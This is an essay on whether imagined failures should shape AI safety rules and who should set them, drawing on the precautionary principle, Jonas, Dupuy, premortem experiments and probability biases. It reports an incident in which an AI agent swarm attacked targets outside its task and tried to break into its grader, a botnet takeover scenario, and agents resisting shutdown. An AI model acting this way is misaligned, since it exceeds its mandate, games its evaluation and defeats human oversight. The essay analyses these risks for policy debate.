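# Cautionary Tales, Safety Regulation and Who Should Decide the Future of Powerful Technology

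## What should guide the rules and who should make them

Governments and companies often have to write safety rules for a powerful technology before anyone has seen it fail badly, so people argue over how much weight to give imagined failures and who should have the power to act on them. Both questions arose in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI) in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents acting outside its instructions could soon do catastrophic damage, and proposed that the industry slow down. Within days, the technology critic Dave Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was right about the dangers of a commercial race but was the wrong person to set its pace.

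In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a note to his newsletter readers on the same day, Karpf (2026) supports a slower pace provided that governments impose it. So the two men differ less over the warning than over what should follow from it, and it helps to separate two questions. The first is whether a safety rule is justified only after somebody has been hurt, or whether a credible account of how people could get hurt is enough. The second is whether the developers, a government or the citizens should decide, and who can overrule them.

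Whether a catastrophe scenario is convincing and who should manage the technology are separate questions. Someone who finds a scenario convincing may conclude that the engineers who know the system best should manage it, or that people with a fortune at stake are the last who should. In practice, people tend to answer the two questions together, because they rely on their general attitudes to regulation instead of considering either one. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a brake on technology and a path to regulatory capture (the bending of public rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern), while people outside that circle see it as a check on corporate power. Neither view depends on whether a catastrophe is plausible, and Amodei thought both were too simple.

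### Four combinations

People hold all four combinations of answers. The evidence for three of them comes from *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which compares one manifesto-style text from each of three camps in the AI debate. In the table, "trusted" means trusted to steer the technology without compulsion.

| | Developers trusted | Developers not trusted |
|---|---|---|
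| **Catastrophe stories taken seriously** | Anthropic, with reservations | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on catastrophic AI risk |
| **Catastrophe stories dismissed** | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist | Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group focused on present harms |

MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2025) that an AI more capable than humans would pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, on purpose or as a side effect. It also criticizes the laboratories for not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". It proposes an internationally coordinated off switch, which would take the decision away from developers.

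Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) mostly fits its cell. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he associates cautionary views with outdated Frankenstein and Terminator tropes, praises "builders" as the agents of progress, and treats regulators as an obstacle. But he trusts markets and entrepreneurs in general, and someone could share that faith in competition and still worry about a market with only a few competitors.

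Oldenburg and Papyshev read DAIR as rejecting both the panic of the first camp and the triumphalism of the second, as distractions from harms such as surveillance and labour exploitation. The DAIR text they analysed dates from 2022, before either of the other two, so it cannot be a reply to them. It does put community needs above market demands, and it defends the choice not to build a harmful system at all. DAIR also wants people to imagine better futures, so it objects to particular stories rather than to storytelling itself. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) is a clearer example of the position Oldenburg and Papyshev describe. It criticises both utopian and dystopian narratives and argues that claims over what an AI system does should be made against the company operating it. Part of Rehak's case rests on the view that every existing system is a narrow tool for one domain. That is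 no longer true of the systems of 2026, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on it.

Anthropic is the loosest fit of the four. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company's explanation that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and that it builds AI anyway as "a calculated bet" that developers focused on safety should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Anthropic is therefore trusting some developers, chiefly itself. But a post by Amadori on the forum LessWrong also quotes Amodei calling for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of aircraft. He belongs in this cell because he argues, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws are slow, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set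 standards" while the legislation catches up.

### Fiction, scenario, forecast and incident

"Stories" is too broad a word for what these people accept or dismiss. Amodei opens an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with a scene from the film *Contact*, then criticises people who warned about AI in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and objects that such labels lower the standing of more worried people without answering them. Both complaints have some merit, and judging them requires distinguishing between the kinds of material involved.

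In the scene from *Contact*, a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei borrows the scene to ask his readers the same question. This is a fair use of fiction, because a film can bring to mind an outcome that nobody had considered. A cautionary tale is a story that shows a technology going wrong so that people will act to prevent it. It is not evidence of how likely the outcome is, because the writer chose the ending.

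An expert scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold, which its author offers as possible but not necessarily likely. Amodei gave one in September when he warned that agents as badly behaved as some that already exist, but more capable, could in six to twelve months seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike the plot of a film, this scenario can be criticized step by step, and a security engineer can say which step would fail. But the scenario as a whole is hard to refute. Amodei said only that it could happen and gave no probability, so he will not have been wrong if September 2027 passes without such a botnet.

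A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, and others can score it once they know the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimated that the cost of a leading model's final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. It concluded that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg follows Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions in 2023 dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year, near the bottom of Epoch's range, so the forecast could narrowly succeed or fail, depending partly on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Epoch could extend a trend because companies have trained many models. No comparable series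 exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasts of them rest much more on judgment.

Incident reports can establish that real systems are capable of a behaviour, which no scenario can do, but not how common it is or what a stronger system would do. The incident behind Amodei's warning involved the rival developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Even the cause of an incident may remain unclear. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, leaves undecided whether the recent hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from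 ordinary negligence across the industry.

Amodei's argument combines several of these. He starts from a documented incident, adds an expectation about how quickly capabilities will grow, and arrives at a scenario. A sceptic can accept the incident and reject the expectation, or accept both and doubt that misbehaviour increases with ability, but calling the scenario science fiction addresses neither point.

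### The precautionary principle

Decision theorists classify decisions by how much people know before they act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have no meaningful or precise probabilities. Under ignorance, they lack even a full list of outcomes. Forecasts are most useful under risk. Under uncertainty, scenarios are often the best material available, and fiction may occasionally suggest a possible outcome that people had missed. The precautionary principle is an attempt to say what regulators should do when they lack probabilities. Its advocates point to substances such as asbestos, where officials waited for proof of a link to lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe harm.

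The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government may still do nothing for another reason, for example because every available measure costs too much.

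The standard strong version of the precautionary principle came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, activists, treaty negotiators and others at Wingspread in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also agreed that the proponent of the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The libertarian Cato Institute points out that the strong version drops both the limitation to serious or irreversible damage and the condition that measures be cost-effective.

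For AI, the two wordings would have very different effects. Under the Rio wording, a credible scenario would be enough reason not to delay a low-cost measure such as compulsory incident reporting. Under the Wingspread wording, a developer would have to vouch that a model is harmless, and regulators would have to consider not building it at all. The aviation-style regulation that Amodei has asked for goes some way towards the stronger Wingspread version.

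The Wingspread participants also wrote into their principle that the process must be open, informed and democratic, and must include the people whom the decision may affect. The Rio text addresses states and covers citizens' participation separately, in Principle 10. A reader can therefore agree with the Wingspread participants that the developer bears the burden of proof, but disagree with them about who should judge whether the developer has met it.

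Some philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact decision rule. The best-known candidate is maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the former, giving up 8 points in good circumstances to gain 1 in bad ones. That looks excessive, and Stephen Gardiner accordingly restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

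- reliable probabilities are unavailable
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum
- the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Much of the dispute over AI stories concerns the last of these. David Resnik, who defends a milder rule of reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, adds that plausible does not mean probable. Scientific arguments can make a threat credible even when its chance of coming true is tiny. (The usual objection, that such a rule can paralyse decision-makers, belongs to the case against stories.)

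### Why so few companies are involved

Who should make the rules is an especially pressing question in AI because only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while SpaceXAI, which had the least of the five, had the equivalent of about 600,000. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that California's frontier AI law applies to five to eight companies.

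High costs limit how many companies can develop the most advanced AI. A typical one-gigawatt data centre takes $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums are far larger than the cost of any single training run, partly because they also cover serving users and partly because leaders must run many expensive experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI explains that followers can skip many of these experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on data from their models. Borrowing mainly helps companies that are already near the front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion.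 For most of that debt, Google or the chip designer Broadcom has promised to absorb part of the losses if payments stop. A newcomer would presumably struggle to find such guarantors.

Still, a few companies hold the lead in AI, but the technology as a whole is more widely spread. Most AI computing power probably lies outside the frontier laboratories, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trails the closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A rule that binds five companies can therefore govern what they build and release, but it does much less to limit what everyone else can run half a year later.

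## The case for letting imagined failures shape precautions

A government that follows the precautionary principle can act before anyone has proof of harm, but it still needs some idea of the harm it is trying to prevent. People usually get that idea from experience. Engineers study bridges that fell, and doctors study patients injured by a drug. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that such experience comes too late for some modern technologies, and that people then have a duty to imagine the damage beforehand.

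### Giving the bad prognosis more weight

Jonas (1972) had claimed in an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, that the technology of the previous fifty years had changed the basis of ethics. People can now do things whose effects last much longer than anyone can foresee. A farmer who loses a harvest to a bad crop rotation can correct the mistake the next year, but a society that changes the climate may get no second try, and many of the people who will suffer are not alive yet.

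In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy describes a puzzle. People are obliged to foresee the consequences of powerful technologies because those consequences could be so large, but the technologies are too complex for foresight to be possible, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. In practice, Jonas asked for less than prediction. He wanted people to search for what could go wrong and, where a good and a bad prognosis are both credible, to give the bad one more weight. He called this method a "heuristics of fear". People often discover what they value only when they see it under threat, so the fear of an imagined loss can show them what to protect. Because the victims are in the distant future, this fear does not arise by itself and people have to cultivate it.

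On this view, the bad prognosis deserves more weight because wrongly ignoring it may mean losing something nobody can restore, while people who wrongly ignore a hopeful forecast can usually pursue the improvement later. Jonas added that a person may gamble his own fortune, but no one is entitled to gamble the existence of humanity.

The asymmetry is only as strong as the claim that the harm is irreversible. If a harm can be repaired, his rule has no special force. Some missed benefits are also permanent, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. The rule therefore suits extinction or ecological collapse much better than a harm like a bad year for employment.

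Jonas was less careful about who should act on the fear. He suggested that stopping an ecological crisis might require tyranny and a noble lie, and critics accused him of eco-authoritarianism. A kinder reading is that he meant this as another warning, to persuade people to change willingly before someone forced them to. Either way, the duty to imagine harm does not imply that the task should belong to an elite.

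### Knowing about a disaster without believing in it

Imagining a disaster is useful only if people believe it could happen. Dupuy thinks the main obstacle to action is that "we do not believe what we know", rather than the lack of certainty blamed under the precautionary principle. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany seemed both probable and impossible until it came in August 1914, and almost ordinary afterwards. Dupuy also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks a solution exists.

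Dupuy's remedy is a change of viewpoint, which he illustrates in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses as a mourner and goes into the city. When people ask him who has died, he replies that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

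Dupuy generalises from this, arguing that people should imagine themselves after the catastrophe, looking back on it as something fixed. The image has to be terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act. But if they act and succeed, that future never arrives, so it is hard to see how it could have guided them. He answers that the catastrophe must remain part of the future as an accident with a very small probability, which prevention never quite removes. Many readers will not accept the theory of time behind this answer, in which past and future determine each other in a loop, but the practical advice does not depend on it. Asking people to suppose that a disaster has happened and explain how is different from asking them whether it could happen, and psychologists can test whether people respond differently.

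Dupuy's diagnosis is harder to accept as a general rule. His evidence consists of historical episodes and anecdotes, which he uses mainly to explain inaction on threats he considers well established, such as climate change. Where experts disagree about the danger, as many do about AI, uncertainty may be a good explanation for why people hesitate.

Both philosophers also noticed that a successful warning looks like a mistake afterwards. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas's answer: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He therefore thought it unjust to mock the alarmists later because things turned out less badly. This is fair, but somebody who was wrong can offer the same excuse. Dupuy provides a way to tell the two apart. He points out that, on the ordinary view of time, a preventive warning is a claim about what would have happened if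 nobody had acted. Such a claim can be investigated. If nobody took the precaution and the disaster still did not come, the warning gets no credit. If only some places took it, what happened in the others shows roughly what it prevented.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, gave the best-known account of the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know what effects it will have, but by the time they can see the effects, change has become slow and expensive. He called this the "dilemma of control", as *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) recounts. His example was the car, because a government in 1908 could have altered its design or use without much trouble but could not have anticipated the air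 pollution.

The second half of the dilemma is as much political as technical. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of late control to the groups that by then have an interest in keeping the technology. People have also adjusted their behaviour to it. By the time a city wants fewer cars, its residents have bought houses they can reach only by driving.

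Early in a technology's development, when it is still easy to change, imagination can suggest possible effects to a regulator, though it cannot establish which will occur. According to Stafforini's summary, however, Collingridge himself wanted people to stop trying to improve their predictions and to make decisions that are reversible, corrigible and flexible, so that they keep control of a technology even after it has spread.

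This advice and Jonas's are closer than they look, because a regulator who wants to keep a decision reversible has to imagine how it might become irreversible. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers if something unexpectedly goes wrong, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it. A regulator can see that publishing the weights needs more thought beforehand without knowing what will go wrong.

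Governments have sometimes made rules at the early stage. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, interviewed Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, about when the demand for proof becomes a licence for catastrophe. Nemitz pointed to civilian nuclear power, where countries passed laws on the risks before the plants started operating, and an international agency received wide powers of inspection. The precedent is a good one, though lawmakers did not rely on imagination alone. They had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they still had to imagine an accident at a power station. Nemitz conceded that nuclear energy later had a catastrophic impact, so early rules did not prevent every disaster.

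### How likely a disaster has to be

None of this settles how much to spend on an imagined failure. A simple expected-value test helps. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss which a precaution would remove, and *c* the precaution's full cost, including lost benefits and any new dangers it creates. The precaution is worth it when

*p × r × L > c*, or equivalently *p > c ÷ (r × L)*.

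Suppose the loss is 1,000, the precaution removes half of it and costs 2. The precaution then saves 500 if the disaster strikes, so it pays whenever the probability exceeds 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. The threshold moves a great deal if the other numbers change:

| Loss | Share removed | Cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 20% |

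To use the test, people only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, which is often much easier than estimating it exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that the botnet Amodei described would cause $200 billion in damage and that a $100 million safeguard would prevent a tenth of it. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of such a botnet is above 0.5%. A security engineer who would refuse to say whether the chance is 2% or 20% could still agree that it is above 0.5%.

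A story mainly helps people estimate *L* and *r*. It can show how large the damage might be and where a precaution would interrupt the course of events, but the probability has to come from another source. People who don't look for that probability commit probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is.

The test also gives a precise meaning to weighting the bad prognosis. In its plain form, a loss of 10 exactly offsets a gain of 10. Someone who shares Jonas's view of irreplaceable things might count their loss double, which halves the first threshold to 0.2%. But the weight has to be finite. If the loss counts as infinite, every precaution with any chance of helping passes, whatever its downsides, and the opposite precaution also passes if someone imagines an infinite loss from the first.

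Dupuy would reject the whole exercise. He complains that since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, economists have filled gaps in their knowledge with subjective probabilities, which reflect only the consistency of a person's choices, and then calculated as if the gaps were gone. He thinks this is especially misleading for one-off catastrophes and for systems with tipping points. An ecosystem, for example, may absorb abuse for a long time and then collapse abruptly, so a cost-benefit analysis shows almost no cost until it is too late for the analysis to be useful.

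He is right that a made-up 3% is not a measurement. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose among precautions, so it will compare them even if it refuses to do so openly. The calculation can also include a possible tipping point, as a larger loss with its own probability. The objection is decisive in a narrower case, when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, because the test then gives no answer and the choice depends on how much risk people are willing to bear.

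### When waiting pays

Many proposed precautions are delays, and people tend to treat delay as the safe option. Whether it is depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose that deploying a system now gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Waiting costs 2. If the wait reveals which case holds, the developer deploys in the good case and abandons the system in the bad one. The expected values are:

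- deploy now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- wait and learn which case holds: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7
- wait, learn nothing and deploy anyway: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 2.

Compared with immediate deployment, the useful wait is better by 3 and the useless wait is worse by 2. Real testing falls between the two. If tests never reject a good system but catch only some bad ones, they have to catch more than 40% of the bad ones for waiting to be better than deploying immediately. If a test catches every bad system but wrongly rejects a third of the good ones, waiting is only as good as deploying immediately.

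Delay can also be worthwhile without any new information, if people use the time to build protection. In the same example, a safeguard that cut the loss from 50 to below 30 would justify the wait. Delay that brings neither information nor protection postpones the risk without reducing it, and adds the drawbacks of waiting. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will learn or build during it.

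The example assumes that deployment is final. If the developer can instead withdraw the system at the first sign of trouble and lose only 5, immediate deployment is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, more than the best option that involves waiting. This calculation illustrates Collingridge's advice and is the best argument for gradual release, but the argument fails if the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe itself.

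### What the premortem experiments measured

Psychologists have studied, on a small scale, whether imagining failure is useful. The method with the most research behind it is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

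This is close to Noah's trick, applied in an office. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Here the exercise worked more by giving people permission to say what they knew than by stimulating their imagination.

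Klein supported the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that an event has already occurred. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein therefore misstated the result when he wrote that prospective hindsight raised people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

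Later studies mostly measured confidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a cybersecurity plan and again found that imagining failure reduced confidence more than imagining success or doing a filler task. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident to begin with, as planners often are, but neither experiment tested whether the plans would have worked.

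The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also reports. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams used either ordinary brainstorming or the premortem. A panel that did not know which technique each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and more of the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

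There is also a little evidence on behaviour, and it is mixed. In timed field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and they took no longer to plan. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), based on work with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed their imagined failures more on luck and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. They were thinking about their own individual performance, so the finding may not apply to teams. It would be worrying if it did, because an AI company that imagined its own disaster might think first of hackers and rivals rather than its own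 testing.

Together, the experiments give decent support to the claim that assuming a failure helps people think of more ways it could happen, and some support to the claim that the extra ideas are good. They do not show that people can foresee how a new technology will affect a whole society, since the engineers with the torpedo, for example, were dealing with something they already knew a lot about.

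Using premortems in government creates another difficulty. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used them on government strategy, warn that leaks can undermine support for a plan and that participants may weaken it in a futile effort to minimise all risk. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This secrecy may well make people more candid, but it prevents citizens from checking which failures officials considered or why they dismissed them.

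### The objection that one can imagine anything

One objection is that if an imagined failure is enough to justify a precaution, someone can justify any precaution by inventing a suitable failure. This is true when the failure is merely possible, but the objection is much weaker when someone explains how the failure would happen, because other people can examine the steps.

If a disaster requires five steps, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 3%, well above the 0.4% threshold in the first example. If it requires ten, the probability is about 0.1% and the same precaution is no longer justified. Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing while making it less likely, so somebody has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* makes this easier. Even a film can be a starting point if someone turns it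 into a question that experts can answer, as Ronald Reagan did in 1983 when he watched *WarGames* and then asked whether a break-in to military computers was really possible.

The story also doesn't have to be right in every detail. One person may fear that AI agents will spread across the internet on their own, and another that criminals will hijack them, but both want the operator to be able to shut the agents down. The case for a shutdown mechanism depends on the combined probability of all the stories in which it would help, which can be much higher than the probability of any one of them. A precaution that would help in only one elaborate story deserves more suspicion.

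Defenders of cautionary tales weaken their case when they treat a film's resemblance to the present as proof of foresight. In United Nations University's *Movies and Robotics Foretold the 4th Industrial Revolution*, Busani Ngcaweni and Tshilidzi Marwala argue that films such as *The Matrix* and *RoboCop* foretold the present and that people should heed their warnings. They name inventions that arrived, such as drones and facial recognition, but don't count those that did not. They also make sensible proposals for regular audits and outside evaluation of AI systems, but the merits of these proposals don't depend on the films.

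People can also describe failures for which nobody can suggest a mechanism. The value-of-waiting example suggests that a story of this kind cannot justify a costly restriction but may justify spending a small amount to find out whether a mechanism exists, if somebody can name an experiment or measurement that would help settle the question.

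## The case that imagined failures distort decisions

The expected-value test is only useful if people look for a probability after a story has frightened them. Critics of cautionary tales doubt that most people do, and think that those who do will often get the probability wrong, because the quality of a story is a poor guide to how likely its events are.

### Vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

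In *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only to people who look at some of the risks in a situation and ignore the rest. Two of the causes he names for this selective attention relate directly to stories.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common things are easier to remember, but so are recent and dramatic ones. After an earthquake, for example, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises, then falls steadily as the memory fades. When a technology has no record of disasters, films can supply the examples. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that both experts and ordinary citizens turn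 to fiction when they think about the end of the world, because history offers so few cases.

The other cause is probability neglect, which Sunstein (2002) described in an earlier essay, *Probability Neglect*. People who neglect probability are so focused on the outcome that they don't consider how likely it is, whereas people who rely on the availability heuristic do consider the likelihood but estimate it poorly.

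His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined that they were about to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and said how much they would pay to get out of it. For some, the bad outcome was a $20 penalty. For others, it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments were:

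| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, people offered eighteen times as much to avoid the penalty, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. If people valued avoiding the shock strictly by its probability, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of it would pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance.

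The shocks were imaginary, and later evidence is mixed. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times larger, the average offer rose by 173% among students who had read a plain description, and by 81% among those who had read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a replication database, lists a failed attempt to reproduce another result from the shock paper, about attractive outcomes. In support of the effect, *Money does not stink* describes an experiment in which people gambled with real unpleasant smells and with sums of money they considered equally bad. They took less account of the probabilities when they gambled with smells. So the effect probably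 exists for unpleasant outcomes, but the exact figures in the table are not reliable.

The effect may be much larger for technologies that make people angry as well as afraid. Sunstein describes studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which tends to outrage people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that does not. Outrage raised the threat people perceived almost as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the actual risk. Even after the researchers explained how the risk compared with ordinary ones, outrage had nearly the same effect as a 2,000-fold increase. A machine that turns on its makers would presumably provoke outrage, as nuclear waste does.

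Fear can also distort how people judge a technology's benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, replicated an earlier finding that people who learn that a technology is riskier also judge it to be less useful, although higher risk does not imply lower usefulness. A story meant only to show how large the loss might be can therefore lead people to undervalue the benefits they would give up by taking a precaution.

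Some of Sunstein's evidence, however, supports the storytellers. People often treat a small risk as if it were zero. In one study he cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%, which is large enough to justify the effort of fastening a belt. A vivid story can make people notice a risk they had wrongly dismissed, and Sunstein advises governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to describe the worst case rather than recite statistics. But the same technique works for dangers that are not genuine, so somebody has to estimate the risk before deciding whether to tell the story.

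### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

Scenario writers usually explain how a disaster would come about, and the explanation makes the disaster seem more likely. But two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge the combination to be more probable than one of its parts, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy.

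They tested professionals as well as students. In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and averaged 0.47%. The forecasters gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one, although the longer story could not happen unless the shorter one did too.

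Tversky and Kahneman explain that the invasion provides a cause for the diplomatic break. People find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, so they start from the easier figure and do not reduce it enough. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and 58% judged it more probable that he was over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than that he had suffered a heart attack. When the researchers made the statement about age refer to a second, unrelated man, which removed the causal link, the figure dropped to 29%.

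The forecasters may not have been irrational. Each saw only one version of the question, so the mention of Poland may have alerted some of them to a possibility they had overlooked. If so, the group with the shorter question lacked imagination, and the longer story improved the estimate. This is a fair reading of the Istanbul result and fits the premortem experiments, but it does not explain the heart attack question, where students saw both statements side by side. The word "probable" cannot be the only cause of the error either, since most students made the same kind of mistake when they chose which sequence of die rolls to bet on, even with real money at stake.

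In the blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applies the lesson by inviting readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. A reader who finds every step likely should still expect the scenario not to happen. With even odds at each step, the probability is the 3% calculated earlier.

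But a government rarely needs to know whether one particular story will come true. It wants to know whether something of that kind will happen. Suppose there are twenty independent scenarios in which an AI system causes a disaster, each with a probability of 3%. The probability that at least one occurs is

*1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.*

A critic could correctly call each of the twenty scenarios unlikely and still be badly wrong about the danger. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who reason from scenarios tend to judge an outcome more probable if it follows from one chain of likely steps than if it could arise in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. This habit can therefore make people overestimate the probability of a single detailed story and underestimate that of the whole class of failures.

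The 46% figure depends heavily on the scenarios being independent. Suppose instead that all twenty require AI agents to be able to resist being shut down, that there is a 10% chance of this becoming true, and that each scenario would then have a 30% chance of occurring. Each scenario still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is now just under 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of them can happen. Twenty stories by writers who share an assumption are therefore much weaker evidence than twenty stories that have little in common.

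### Fiction chosen for drama

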